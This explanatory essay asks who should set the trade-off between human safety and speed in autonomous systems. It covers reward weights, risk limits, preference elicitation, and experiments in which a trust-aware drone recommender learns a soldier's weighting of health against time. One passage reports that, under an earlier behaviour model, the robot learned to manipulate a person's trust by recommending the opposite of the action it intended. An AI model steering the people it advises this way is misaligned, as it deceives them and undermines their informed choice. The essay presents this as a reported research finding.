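# Who should set the trade-off between human safety and speed in autonomous systems: the designer, the operator or the public

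## The trade-off and the people who could set it

An autonomous system is a machine that uses sensor data to choose its actions without a person directing each step. Examples include self-driving cars, delivery robots and some military drones. Such a machine can often finish a job sooner by exposing someone to more danger. A car can merge into a smaller gap in traffic, and a drone that advises a soldier can recommend a faster but less safe course of action. Himmelreich (2020), in *Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy*, calls the road version the mobility–safety trade-off and finds it in ordinary manoeuvres such as merging onto a highway or turning left across oncoming traffic.

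Every machine that must trade safety against speed needs some rule for how much danger a saved minute is worth, and people disagree about who should set it. Operators, who use or work alongside the machine and can give it instructions, have a claim. So do risk bearers (anyone the machine may hurt, operator or not), designers, employers and governments. Their claims conflict because the person who saves time is often not the person who might get hurt.

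### How a saved minute gets a price

A machine might accept a 1-in-100,000 risk of killing someone to save one minute, and refuse anything riskier. Over 100,000 such choices, it would trade one expected death for 100,000 minutes, or about 69 days, of saved time. One death is the average, but in any particular run of 100,000 choices there is a 37 per cent chance that nobody dies, and some chance that two or three people do.

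The designers may have set the rate without ever typing the number 100,000, by picking a braking distance or a minimum gap in traffic that looked right on the test track. An outsider could still work out the rate from the machine's behaviour. If the machine takes a risk *p* of a death to save *t* minutes, its behaviour implies that a death counts as at most *t*/*p* minutes, and if it doesn't take the risk, at least *t*/*p* minutes. With enough choices of both kinds, the outsider can narrow down the rate from above and below.

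Governments also set such rates. In 1987 the US federal government let states raise the speed limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65 mph. Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2002), in *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life*, estimated that the higher limit raised speeds by about 3.5 per cent and fatality rates by roughly 35 per cent. Ashenfelter told The Daily Princetonian, in *Professors calculate monetary statistical value of human life* (2002), that the totals were 45 million hours saved and 360 lives lost, or 125,000 hours (7.5 million minutes, a little over 14 years) per life. The machine in the worked example is set to trade a life for one seventy-fifth of that time.

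Ashenfelter and Greenstone value the hours saved at the average wage and get $1.54 million per death in 1997 dollars, with a sampling error of perhaps a third. They treat this as an upper limit on what the public would pay to avoid a death, since a state that adopted the higher speed limit must have valued the time saved more than the lives lost. That reasoning assumes that legislators foresaw both the time saved and the deaths, and they may not have.

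A rate that nobody wrote down can also vary from one situation to another. Suppose a car takes a 1-in-100,000 risk to save a minute at a junction but refuses a 1-in-1,000,000 risk to save a minute on the motorway. If its makers had it wait at the junction and take the motorway risk instead, the passengers would arrive at the same time with a tenth of the risk. This is a good practical argument for writing the rate down. The one exception is when the two risks fall on different people, because someone may have reason to treat a pedestrian's risk differently from a passenger's.

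### Weights, limits and "safety always first"

Engineers can write the rate into a reward function, the formula that scores outcomes and that the system tries to maximise. For the machine above it could be as short as this:

score = −(100,000 × probability of a death) − (1 × minutes taken)

The 100,000 and the 1 are weights, numbers that set how much one goal counts against another. A 1-in-100,000 risk subtracts one point, the same as a minute, so at that level the two options tie. Multiplying both weights by ten would not change any choice, because only their ratio matters. If the designers choose the weights and apply them to every user, the machine has a fixed objective.

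A machine that always put safety first would rarely go anywhere. Time would count only as a tie-breaker between equally safe options, and moving nearly always carries some risk that staying parked does not. If the machine started in the middle lane of a motorway, it would move to the safest spot it could reach and stay there. Safety therefore has to be weighed against time, even though comparing a death with a minute can seem indecent.

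Even then it would not be perfectly safe. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which proposed formal driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, points out that a car surrounded by other cars can do nothing to guarantee that none of them will hit it. A driver who planned for the worst that every other road user might do could not drive at all. Roboticists call the result the freezing robot problem. In the original definition, which *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) quotes, the planner finds every forward path unsafe and the robot "freezes in place". Milder versions, such as a car creeping across an intersection, appear well before that point.

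German lawmakers have run into the same difficulty. In *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) point to a clause in the country's regulation on autonomous vehicles that requires the authorities to revoke a permit if hazards to life and limb "cannot be ruled out". They argue that this wording, taken at face value, prohibits the vehicles altogether. Another clause sets a quite different standard, comparing the danger with the general risk typical of local traffic. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is more consistent. It says that a vehicle travels safely if it meets an "acceptably safe standard", and it requires a minister to set out principles for what that means, with the safety of careful and competent human drivers as the minimum.

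In *Risk and Rights*, the philosopher Steigleder describes the problem as it arises in moral theory. If people have a right not to be harmed, they also seem to have a right not to be put at risk of harm. But ordinary life in a technological society constantly creates risks for others, so an unqualified right not to be put at risk would have very implausible results.

The part of "safety first" worth keeping is a hard limit on risk that no weight or user setting may override. Without one, a machine that simply adds up weighted risk and time could accept any risk if it saved enough time. At the example machine's rate, saving 1,000 minutes (under 17 hours) would justify a 1-in-100 chance of killing someone. The machine still needs weights to choose among the many options that fall within the limit.

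Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner for cars that has both a risk limit and a trade-off between risk, comfort and mobility. At each time step the software generates a set of candidate paths. For each path and each road user, it multiplies the probability of a collision by the likely harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. The software rejects any path above the "maximum acceptable risk" when an acceptable path exists, so the car stays behind a cyclist if overtaking would breach the limit. It then picks the acceptable path with the lowest combined penalty for risk, discomfort and reduced mobility. If no path is acceptable, the software minimises risk alone, so the car may exceed the limit in an emergency but never to save time.

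Somebody still has to pick the maximum. Geisslinger and colleagues observe that authorities already do so implicitly when they set an urban speed limit that weighs risk against traffic flow. In *Online Risk-Bounded Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Dynamic Environments* (2019), the car took longer to clear a junction when the bound on risk was tighter, because the planner needed more time to confirm that it was within the bound. With a loose bound, the car moved sooner but failed more often. The paper leaves open who picks the bound, and a user could do it in advance.

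Even a strict ranking of rules that puts avoiding collisions first can depend on a number the engineer chooses. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) compares possible paths for a car under rules in order of priority, with the rule against collisions first. One common way to measure the risk of breaking a rule, value at risk, disregards a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes. If the engineer disregards the worst 1 in 1,000, a path with a small chance of collision ranks best. If the engineer disregards any less, that path becomes unacceptable and a path that breaks only lesser rules ranks best, even though the rule against collisions comes first in both cases.

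### Four roles and five candidates

A decision about how much safety to trade for speed involves someone who makes it, someone who bears the risk, someone who gains the time and someone who answers for the result. In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, Hansson (2018) starts by sorting people into the first three roles. One person can fill several of them, and the next step is to look for ethically troubling combinations.

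A woman who crosses an empty desert alone in a self-driving truck she programmed herself fills all four roles, and few people would object to whatever rate she picked. If there is a cyclist on the road, she still chooses the rate and gains the time, but the cyclist shares the danger and gains nothing. An employer who speeds up a warehouse robot chooses the rate and profits from it, while the workers bear the risk and gain time only if they get to go home early.

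When software applies the trade-off, it is easy to lose track of who is responsible for the result. Cooper and Levy (2022), in *Fast or Accurate?*, examine a related engineering trade-off between accuracy and speed. A car's sensors can disagree, and reconciling them takes time, so engineers must decide how much accuracy is enough before the car acts. In 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, failed for more than six seconds to resolve conflicting readings about a pedestrian, and killed her. A slower decision is not always safer, because waiting for certainty can also be dangerous. Cooper and Levy argue that when such settings are buried in the software, manufacturers end up deciding questions of public safety without public debate, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a crash came from a deliberate setting or a bug. They describe an American system in which carmakers certify their own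 vehicles and the federal safety agency's main power is to recall them later.

Five parties could plausibly set the rate. The best short case for each runs as follows:

- The designer can see that a risk too small for any one user to notice adds up to a predictable number of injuries across thousands of machines.
- The operator knows what this particular minute is worth, and a person's freedom includes the freedom to make some mistakes.
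- The risk bearer is the one who will be injured or dead if somebody else gets the number wrong.
- The commander or employer is responsible for the whole job, including the people who suffer if it finishes late.
- The public authority can bind everyone who shares a road, and can act for strangers who never agreed to the machine's presence.

Himmelreich suggests that passengers set at least some of a car's driving parameters, out of respect for their autonomy. He also holds that a private company may lack the authority to settle certain questions even when its answer is right, and that companies should open any decision affecting basic goods, such as safety, to democratic input. The two suggestions are compatible if a public authority sets the hard limit and the operator sets the weights within it. This arrangement is easy to accept when the operator bears the risk, but when other people bear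 it, the operator can trade their safety for speed within the limit.

### What a person wants and what they would stand by

A system has to find out a person's priorities before it can adopt them. Measuring these priorities is called preference elicitation, and it can be done by asking people, offering them choices or watching their behaviour. When interpreting the results, it helps to distinguish preferences from interests and considered values. A courier at the end of a long shift may have a preference for her delivery robot to hurry across a busy road. Her interest is what is good for her, such as getting home unhurt and keeping her job. Her considered value is what she would endorse on reflection, perhaps that no delivery is worth injuring a stranger.

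Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, treats preferences, interests and values as separate targets for a machine and finds problems with each. People prefer things that harm them, and some want to harm others. They also adapt to bad conditions, so a worker who has spent years beside dangerous machinery may ask for little protection because he has learnt to expect little. Serving people's interests avoids much of this but does not settle how to trade one person's interests against another's. Values, in Gabriel's sense, cover what the machine morally ought to do as an individual or a society defines it, which leaves open who has the right to define it.

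Elicitation measures people's preferences, but its defenders often appeal to considered values. They usually argue that a machine should obey a person's slider setting because it should respect that person's own view of how to live. But the setting a tired courier chooses at eleven at night may be poor evidence of her view. The evidence would be better if she chose the same setting a week later, or after seeing the accident figures.

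As *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) points out, a reward function can encode preferences, well-being or values, depending on how its makers obtained it. Nobody can tell which by inspecting the finished formula, because a weight of 100,000 looks the same in every case. Developers mostly work from preferences, an approach that *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls "preferentist". *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reports that this was still the dominant technical method in August 2026, and objects that current methods for language models treat people's preferences as uniform and unchanging.

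A person's stated preference is what they say they prioritise, for example on a slider, while their revealed preference is what their choices suggest. Economists have long favoured revealed preferences because people can easily say things they don't act on. Revealed preferences are also the basis of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the weights behind a person's behaviour from their choices. But *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that people click on links that neither benefit them nor reflect their values. Gabriel adds that many different reward functions fit the same behaviour, and that choices reveal least about rare situations such as emergencies, where the trade-off between danger and time matters most.

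Small probabilities make it harder still to infer how much people value safety, because people misjudge them, a systematic error that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note among others. Someone who mistakes a 1-in-100,000 risk for a 1-in-1,000 risk will wait a long time to avoid it, and an observer who assumes that she knows the true odds will conclude that she cares a hundred times more about safety than she does. Asking her directly does not solve this problem if the question uses the same odds.

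She may also have no exact rate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that their rankings of options can have gaps. A person may be sure that she would take a one-in-a-billion risk to save an hour and refuse a one-in-a-hundred risk, but have no opinion about a wide range of risks in between. Researchers can model this by recording a range instead of a single weight. But the car must still go or wait at the junction, so if her answer was a range, whoever wrote the software has chosen the point within it.

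## How a drone learns a soldier's priority between health and time

Shreyas Bhat, Joseph Lyons, Cong Shi and X. Jessie Yang have built a system that estimates, as a person uses it, how much weight she gives to safety. The system recommends an action, records whether she takes the advice, and revises its estimate before the next recommendation. She is a student playing a soldier in a computer simulation, and the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research paid for the work. Although nobody can get hurt in the simulation, the method covers the whole process, starting with no knowledge of a person and ending with a number that could replace the one the designers chose.

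### The search mission

*Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023) describes a task in which the participant plays a soldier searching 40 sites in a town, one after another, for gunmen. Before each search, a drone scans the site and reports the chance that a gunman is inside. The participant also sees the average search time with and without an armoured robot, and a recommendation on whether to use the robot. Deploying it takes about 15 seconds and protects the soldier completely. Going in without it saves that time, but the soldier loses 5 health points if a gunman is inside.

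*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) reports a version of the mission in which the participant has 25 minutes for 40 sites, 23 of which contain a gunman. That allows 37.5 seconds per site, and using the armour once takes 40 per cent of this time. Using it at every site would take 10 minutes. Never using it would reduce the soldier's health by 115 points, enough to kill a soldier who started with 100.

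The recommender that advises the soldier does the learning, not the drone. In a 12-person pilot for *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023) told participants that the drone only scans and that a separate "intelligent agent" gives the advice. This agent also has some prior information about the sites that is hidden from the participant, so its advice can be worth following even for someone who has read the drone's report.

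The participant does the work and always makes the final choice, whereas in most earlier research on matching a robot's goals to a person's, the robot did the work and a human supervised. The recommender therefore needs to predict whether she will follow its recommendations. Bhat and Shi took the idea from military projects such as SQUAD-X, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA in which people receive recommendations from air and ground robots, and they call their scenario a simplification.

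### From a weight to a recommendation

The reward function has two terms:

R = −w × (health loss) − (1 − w) × (time loss)

The weight on health, w, lies between 0 and 1, and the weight on time is 1 − w. The participant and the recommender each have a formula of this kind, and their values of w may differ. Bhat and Shi stress that neither formula is the true one. The recommender may put more weight on health than the participant does without either being mistaken.

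A weight translates into a rule for when to use the armour. Let p be the chance of a gunman, h the cost of meeting one unprotected, and c the cost of the delay. Using the armour costs (1 − w)c for certain. Going in without it costs wh if there is a gunman and nothing otherwise, so the expected cost is pwh. The armour is the better choice when pwh is greater than (1 − w)c, which means when

p > (1 − w)c / (wh)

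Suppose h = 1 and c = 0.3. With w = 0.3 the threshold is 0.7, so a soldier would go in unprotected even if the drone reported a 60 per cent chance of a gunman. With w = 0.5 the threshold falls to 0.3, and with w = 0.8 it falls to 0.075.

The threshold depends on w, c and h, and the designers choose the costs c and h. In their 2024 simulations, Bhat and colleagues set both costs to 10, which makes the threshold (1 − w)/w. When w is 0.5, the threshold is 1, so the recommender never has a reason to advise armour. With these costs, equal weights make a short delay count as much as getting shot, even though they sound neutral.

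A system that learns from behaviour can partly make up for an odd choice of costs. A soldier who switches to armour at a 30 per cent threat has a weight of 0.5 if c/h is 0.3, and about 0.77 if c and h are equal. Her threshold is the same either way, so the recommender can still give her the right advice. The designers' choice of costs matters more at the start, before the system has any behaviour to learn from.

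Advice that turns out badly at one site may make the participant less willing to listen at the next, so the recommender does not apply the threshold mechanically. It models the mission as a Markov decision process, a standard way to represent sequential choices in which each action affects the situation that follows. Here, the situation is how much the participant trusts the advice. At each site, the recommender adds the expected reward there to a discounted estimate of later rewards. At the last site there are no later rewards, so it picks the action with the higher immediate expected reward.

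### Keeping track of trust

The calculation represents trust as a number between 0 and 1, using a model from Guo and Yang's *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020). The model describes trust with a Beta distribution, a probability curve over that range with two parameters, α and β. The predicted level of trust is α/(α + β). Each success by the machine adds a fixed amount to α, and each failure adds a fixed amount to β. These amounts and the starting values differ from person to person.

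Guo and Yang chose this form to fit three findings from earlier experiments: trust depends on its previous level, failures usually change it more than successes do, and it stabilizes with experience. In one of their examples, a success adds 20 to α and a failure adds 50 to β. If both start at 100, trust starts at 0.5. One success raises it to about 0.55, while one failure lowers it to 0.40. With the same amounts, trust in a machine that succeeds 90 per cent of the time would settle at about 0.78.

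The model needs a definition of a successful recommendation. A report on whether a threat is present is either right or wrong, but advice that trades health against time can be right for one person and wrong for another. In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022) count a recommendation as a success if following it gave a higher reward than doing the opposite would have, given what was actually inside the building. In the later experiments, a tie also counts as a success, and the two strategies that learn compare rewards using the weights estimated for the participant.

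Under this definition, cautious advice often counts as a failure. If the armour goes into an empty building, the recommendation has failed because the delay brought no benefit. Advising armour when the chance of a threat is 30 per cent is correct for anyone whose threshold is lower, yet it will count as a failure seven times out of ten. In the 2024 simulations, trust could stay low even between a very cautious person and an equally cautious recommender, because the recommender planned by expected outcomes while the simulated person judged it by observed ones. Real people may also judge by observed outcomes, though some would presumably forgive a sensible precaution.

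To fit the model to each participant, the researchers stop the mission clock after every site and ask her to rate her trust on a slider. A real soldier could not do this at every site. Guo and Yang had in mind a more practical schedule, with a rating after every task in training and only occasional ratings afterwards.

Some people's trust is hard to predict even with constant ratings. In the 2022 version of the task, 45 participants searched 100 houses each, and the model's predictions of their trust were off by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Bhat and colleagues sorted the participants into three groups. The model predicted trust well for the "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust was fairly high, and for the "disbelievers", whose trust was low. The "oscillators" changed their trust too quickly for the model to track.

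### What a choice reveals

The recommender also needs a rule that connects trust and priorities to behaviour. In the rule that Bhat and his co-authors use, the participant follows the advice with probability t, her current level of trust. Otherwise she ignores it and decides for herself by bounded rationality, which means that she usually picks the option with the higher expected reward but sometimes picks the other one. Her probability of picking option *a* when she decides for herself is

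q(*a*) = exp(κ × expected reward of *a*) / (the sum of the same expression over both options)

The rationality coefficient, κ, measures how reliably the soldier picks the better option. If κ is 0, she chooses at random, and if it is very large, she almost never errs.

A participant who ignores the advice may still choose the recommended option. The chance that she chooses it is therefore t + (1 − t)q, where t is the chance that she accepts the advice and q is the chance that she would choose that option on her own. The chance that she refuses is (1 − t)(1 − q).

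The 2022 experiment used a cruder rule, in which a person who does not follow the advice does the opposite. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, where Guo, Shi and Yang (2021) introduced that rule, found that it led the robot to manipulate the person's trust deliberately. Under this rule, a robot can steer a person who rejects its advice by recommending the opposite of the intended action. The remedy was an extra reward for gaining trust. According to the 2023 pilot, the newer rule avoids the problem without that reward, provided that the recommender's weights match the person's.

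The drone also could not have learned a person's priorities using the older rule. Under that rule, a person with trust t complies with probability t and refuses with probability 1 − t, whatever her weight w, so her choice gives no evidence about w. Her choice does give evidence under the newer rule, because people with different weights choose differently when they ignore the advice.

The recommender estimates w from that evidence using Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. It keeps a probability for each possible value of w. After every choice, it multiplies each probability by how likely a person with that weight was to make that choice, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

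Suppose the recommender considers only two weights, 0.3 and 0.8, and initially gives each a probability of one half. As before, h = 1 and c = 0.3. The drone reports a threat of 0.2, trust is 0.5, κ is 10, and the recommender advises against armour.

1. For a participant with w = 0.3, going in unprotected has an expected cost of 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, and the armour costs 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Deciding for herself, she would use the armour about 18 per cent of the time.
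2. For a participant with w = 0.8, the costs are 0.16 without the armour and 0.06 with it. She would use the armour about 73 per cent of the time.
3. Refusing the advice means first ignoring it, which has a probability of 0.5, and then choosing armour. The chance of a refusal is therefore about 0.09 for the first participant and 0.37 for the second.
4. If the participant does use the armour, the probability that her weight is 0.8 becomes 0.37/(0.09 + 0.37), or about 0.80.
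5. If she complies, the calculation uses the chances of compliance, which are 0.91 and 0.63. The probability that her weight is 0.8 becomes 0.63/(0.91 + 0.63), or about 0.41.

A refusal therefore moves the estimate much further than compliance does. The gap grows with trust, as the same example shows when trust takes other values:

| Trust | Probability of w = 0.8 after compliance | Probability of w = 0.8 after refusal | Chance of a refusal |
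|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 46% |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.80 | 23% |
| 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 5% |

The more a person trusts the machine, the less her compliance reveals about her priorities. At a trust level of 0.9, she would probably have followed the advice whatever she cared about. A refusal is equally informative at every level of trust, because the factor (1 − t) applies to both candidate weights and cancels out. But a trusting person rarely refuses. It takes about four acts of compliance to cancel the effect of one refusal at a trust level of 0.5, and about 24 at 0.9.

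The same action can also be stronger or weaker evidence of a participant's weight, depending on the advice. If the recommender had advised armour and the participant had used it, the probability that her weight was 0.8 would have risen only to 0.59. Her choice and the threat level would have been the same, but she might have been following the advice.

The system bases its next recommendation on a single weight, the average of w over its current probabilities. In the example, the average starts at 0.55, which puts the threshold at about 0.25, so the recommender advised against armour at a threat of 0.2. After one refusal, the average rises to 0.70 and the threshold falls to about 0.13. If the recommender adopts the new weight, it will advise armour at an identical site. A drawback of averaging is that neither candidate has a weight of 0.55, so the resulting advice may not be what either would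 want.

### Where the estimate starts

The recommender's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns to the values of w before it has observed the participant. Bhat and Shi used two priors. The uniform prior treated every value of w as equally likely. The informed prior, which they produced by running the learning algorithm on data from the 2022 experiment and averaging the results, leaned towards saving health.

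A uniform prior still makes an assumption, because its average is 0.5. With the costs from the simulations, a recommender that starts from that average initially advises against armour at every site. An informed prior avoids this by treating a new participant as average until she gives evidence to the contrary, and the table shows that a trusting person gives very little such evidence.

Suppose, in the same illustrative set-up, that experience with other people has led the recommender to put a 90 per cent probability on w = 0.8. A new participant's actual weight is 0.3, and her trust stays at 0.9. At a threat of 0.2, the recommender advises armour. She would not choose it herself, but she follows the advice more than nine times out of ten. Over 40 such sites, she is most likely to refuse three times. If she does, the recommender still puts a probability of about 0.73 on the wrong weight and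 still advises armour.

In practice, most of those deployments would turn out to be unnecessary, so her trust would probably fall and she would refuse more often. Still, the example shows that someone with unusual priorities who trusts the machine may be left with the average person's trade-off for a long time, and her compliance looks like agreement.

Errors in the trust estimate can also add up. If a participant's trust is really 0.9 and the recommender estimates it at 0.77, an error of the size found in 2022, it will treat each act of compliance as slightly stronger evidence than it is. If the recommender starts from even probabilities, ten acts of compliance with advice against armour would lower its probability of w = 0.8 to 0.20, when it should be 0.36.

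The assumed value of κ greatly affects what can be inferred from even a single choice. In the worked example, the refusal raised the probability of w = 0.8 to 0.80 with κ = 10, but would have raised it only to 0.53 with κ = 1, because a person who often picks the worse option may have used the armour for no particular reason. The simulations in the 2024 chapter set κ to 1 but used costs ten times as large, which is roughly equivalent to κ = 10 with costs around 1. An erratic participant with firm priorities and a steady one who finds the two options nearly equal can make very similar choices.

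### Asking with a slider

Participants also stated their priorities directly. Before each mission they moved a slider between saving health and saving time to show how important each was to them. The recommender's estimate comes from their choices alone. The researchers used the slider setting for a different purpose, to score the mission afterwards:

performance = w × (percentage of health left) + (1 − w) × (percentage of time left)

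The experiment measures each participant's priority in two ways. The preference revealed by her choices can shape the recommender's advice, and the preference she states with a slider is used to score the result. If the two differ, a recommender could match her choices perfectly and still score poorly. Bhat and Shi do not report how closely the two agreed.

Even a close match between the numbers would be hard to interpret, because a slider setting has no fixed meaning. A 15-second deployment is 1 per cent of a 25-minute mission, and a wound is 5 per cent of the soldier's health if he starts with 100 points. A participant who leaves the slider in the middle, at a weight of 0.5, should therefore use armour whenever the threat is above 20 per cent under the performance formula, but never under the reward function in the simulations. Participants use the slider to indicate only relative importance,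 and someone who thinks both goals matter equally could have either rule in mind, or neither.

Asking her about a concrete choice, such as whether she would wait 15 seconds to avoid a 20 per cent chance of a gunman, would remove this ambiguity, but it would not help if she had never thought about the question. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair et al., 2025), a language model guided people through a dialogue in which they criticised an agent's behaviour and worked out what they wanted from it. In studies with 30 participants, which did not concern soldiers or armour, a model that used these dialogues was 9–12 per cent more accurate than a similar one without the reflection. A slider alone does not help a soldier work out what she wants.

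Behaviour can also mislead, and by more than the exaggeration that comes from misjudging small risks. Zhang warns in *Reconciling Model Discrepancies in Human-Robot Teams* that inverse reinforcement learning may infer the opposite of a biased person's real preference. For example, a soldier might wrongly believe that the armoured robot attracts fire and leave it behind to protect her health. The recommender would then lower its estimate of how much she values her health, an error the slider would avoid.

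The slider also avoids the effect of trust on compliance. A participant who follows every recommendation can still set her weight to 0.3, and the recommender would learn more from that setting than from a long run of compliance. Designers could combine the two methods by using the slider setting to build the prior and the person's choices to correct it. They would first have to give the slider a scale that she interprets the same way the software uses it.

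Neither method, as used here, shows what people would do under real fire. All 54 participants in Bhat and Shi's two experiments were students at the University of Michigan, and the soldier's injuries did not physically harm them. In the 2022 version they could earn a bonus of up to $10, depending on their speed and the soldier's final health. The choices of students who played for the bonus reflect their view of the payment scheme as much as their view of danger.

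### Two goals, two actions, one weight

The method assumes that only the soldier's health and the mission's time matter. Bhat and Shi say that it would extend to further goals if the recommender kept a set of probabilities for each additional weight. That would take more computation, and presumably more choices to learn from. Designers would also have to think of the goals in advance. Civilians in the building, for example, do not appear in the reward function, so if a participant avoided the armour out of concern for them, the recommender would treat that choice as a preference for saving time.

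With only two actions, advice is easy to judge because there is only one alternative to compare it with. The behaviour rule would work with any number of options, but the trust model is harder to extend. A recommendation could turn out better than one alternative and worse than another, and it is not obvious whether that should count as a success. It also helps that the recommender and the participant choose from the same two actions. The 2023 pilot relies on this when it treats matching their reward functions as enough to align their values.

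The third assumption, that each person has one stable weight, is the least realistic. *Mutual Adaptation in Human-Robot Co-Transportation with Human Preference Uncertainty* (2025) instead treats a person's preference parameters as uncertain in a related task, where a person and a robot carry something together and must choose among four routes that differ in risk and length. The resulting model matched the order in which people ranked the routes. It allows for variation from one choice to the next, but in a search mission a person's choices may also change for a reason. With ten sites left and little time, a careful soldier may start going in unprotected because the 15 seconds saved could determine whether she finishes.

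The University of Michigan's *Building trust between humans and robots when managing conflicting objectives* acknowledges that a person's strategy may shift in this way even if her preferences do not. The recommender cannot distinguish a change in strategy from a change in preferences, so it would treat the late choices as evidence of a lower weight on health and average them with the earlier ones. The resulting number would describe neither half of the mission. Bhat told the university that removing the assumption was the next step.

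The recommender may also cause some of the change. *Coadaptive Value Alignment* (2026) proposes treating trust, expectations and comfort as hidden states that a machine's actions alter over time. The search mission already handles trust this way, but it assumes that advice does not affect the weight. If 20 cautious recommendations in a row persuaded a participant that caution was wise, the system would wrongly record that she had been cautious all along.

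In a follow-up, *Effects of Learning State Dependence of Reward Weights on Trust*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2025) let the weight vary with the state of the mission. In simulation, this produced better trust and team performance than a constant weight. The researchers had set the risk levels to bring out a difference between the two, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to other missions. They learned how the weight should vary from a separate study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. This shortcut is understandable, because 40 choices provide little data for learning one person's weight for every combination of health and time remaining. But a recommender that used the result would apply a pattern learned from other people to the soldier it was advising.

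## What happened when the robot adopted the person's priority

Once the recommender has estimated the weight a person gives to health, it can base its advice on that weight, or it can keep the designers' weight and use hers only to predict what she will do. Bhat and his co-authors compared both approaches with a recommender that learns nothing about the person.

### Three strategies

The non-learner has a fixed weight and assumes that the participant shares it. It uses that weight to judge whether its advice succeeded, update its estimate of her trust, predict her choices and decide what to recommend.

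The non-adaptive learner estimates the participant's weight from her choices and uses that estimate to judge success, estimate trust and predict behaviour. It still chooses recommendations that maximise reward under the designers' fixed weight.

The adaptive learner estimates in the same way how much weight the participant gives to health, then adopts that weight. If she cares more about health than the designers expected, its advice becomes more cautious.

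The two strategies with a fixed weight can still give different advice, because the plan depends on how the recommender expects the participant to react. Comparing them shows the effect of learning alone, while comparing the two strategies that learn shows the added effect of adopting the participant's priority.

### The results

Each participant completed three 40-site missions, one with each strategy, and the researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour any strategy. Comparing each person's results across the three strategies made sense because people differ so much in how readily they trust a machine.

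The 12 participants in the pilot were engineering students. Bhat and colleagues found that participants rated the adaptive learner highest on a nine-question trust questionnaire and agreed with its advice significantly more often than with that of either alternative. Average trust during the mission, measured with a slider, was significantly higher with the adaptive learner than with the non-learner, but not significantly higher than with the non-adaptive learner.

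Bhat and Shi then reported two larger experiments. In one, 24 people used a system that started with a uniform prior. In the other, 30 people used a system that started with the informed prior. The average results were as follows:

| Measure | Uniform prior: non-learner | Non-adaptive | Adaptive | Informed prior: non-learner | Non-adaptive | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0–1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
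| Trust at the end (0–1) | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Trust questionnaire (0–100) | 34.5 | 35.0 | 60.6 | 74.2 | 71.1 | 68.3 |
| Agreements out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Willingness to rely on it (7-point scale) | 2.16 | 2.38 | 3.58 | 4.34 | 4.10 | 3.70 |
| Workload | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 | 36.9 | 34.5 | 39.0 |
| Performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |

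With the uniform prior, the strategies differed significantly on every measure except performance. Nearly all of the benefit came from the robot adopting the participant's weight. Learning the weight without adopting it raised average trust by only 0.03 and agreements by half a site.

With the informed prior, the only significant difference was that participants were less willing to rely on the adaptive learner than on the non-learner. Bhat and Shi suggest that even small adjustments may have made the advice seem less predictable. The difference may also be due to chance. If there were no real effects, at least one of seven independent measures would cross the usual significance threshold about 30 per cent of the time. These measures overlap, so the true chance is probably somewhat lower, but the result needs replication.

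There is also less evidence for adoption than the number of publications suggests. The 2024 chapter by Bhat and colleagues describes the same 24 people as the uniform-prior experiment. The pilot used the same prior and was reported while data were still being collected, so its 12 participants may be among those 24.

### A bad default and a good one

Adopting the participant's weight beat a badly chosen fixed objective but not a well-chosen one. With the uniform prior, the fixed strategies used the prior's average weight, 0.5. At that weight, the simulations' penalties make a delay as bad as a wound, so the recommender's own objective provides no reason to advise armour.

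The non-learner would score its advice to go in unprotected as a success every time, even when the soldier was shot, because ties count as successes. Participants presumably disagreed with that scoring, and their trust had fallen to 0.33 by the end of the mission.

Bhat and Shi think the informed prior, which favoured health as most participants did, was accurate enough to leave the adaptive learner little to correct. The non-learner's average trust in this experiment was 0.73, higher than the 0.65 the adaptive learner reached from a uniform prior in the other experiment. The comparison is loose because the two experiments involved different people, but it suggests a designer who can get good data about users may gain more from a better default than from personalisation.

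A default only has to be roughly right in this task. In the simulations, the drone's threat readings cluster around 10 and 90 per cent. With equal costs for a wound and a delay, and ignoring any effect on later trust, every weight between about 0.53 and 0.91 leads to the same advice, which is to go in unprotected at 10 per cent and use the armour at 90. A recommender with a weight of 0.6 would therefore suit someone with a weight of 0.85 almost perfectly. If the readings in the experiments clustered in the same way, this would help explain why learning each person's exact weight added so little to a good prior.

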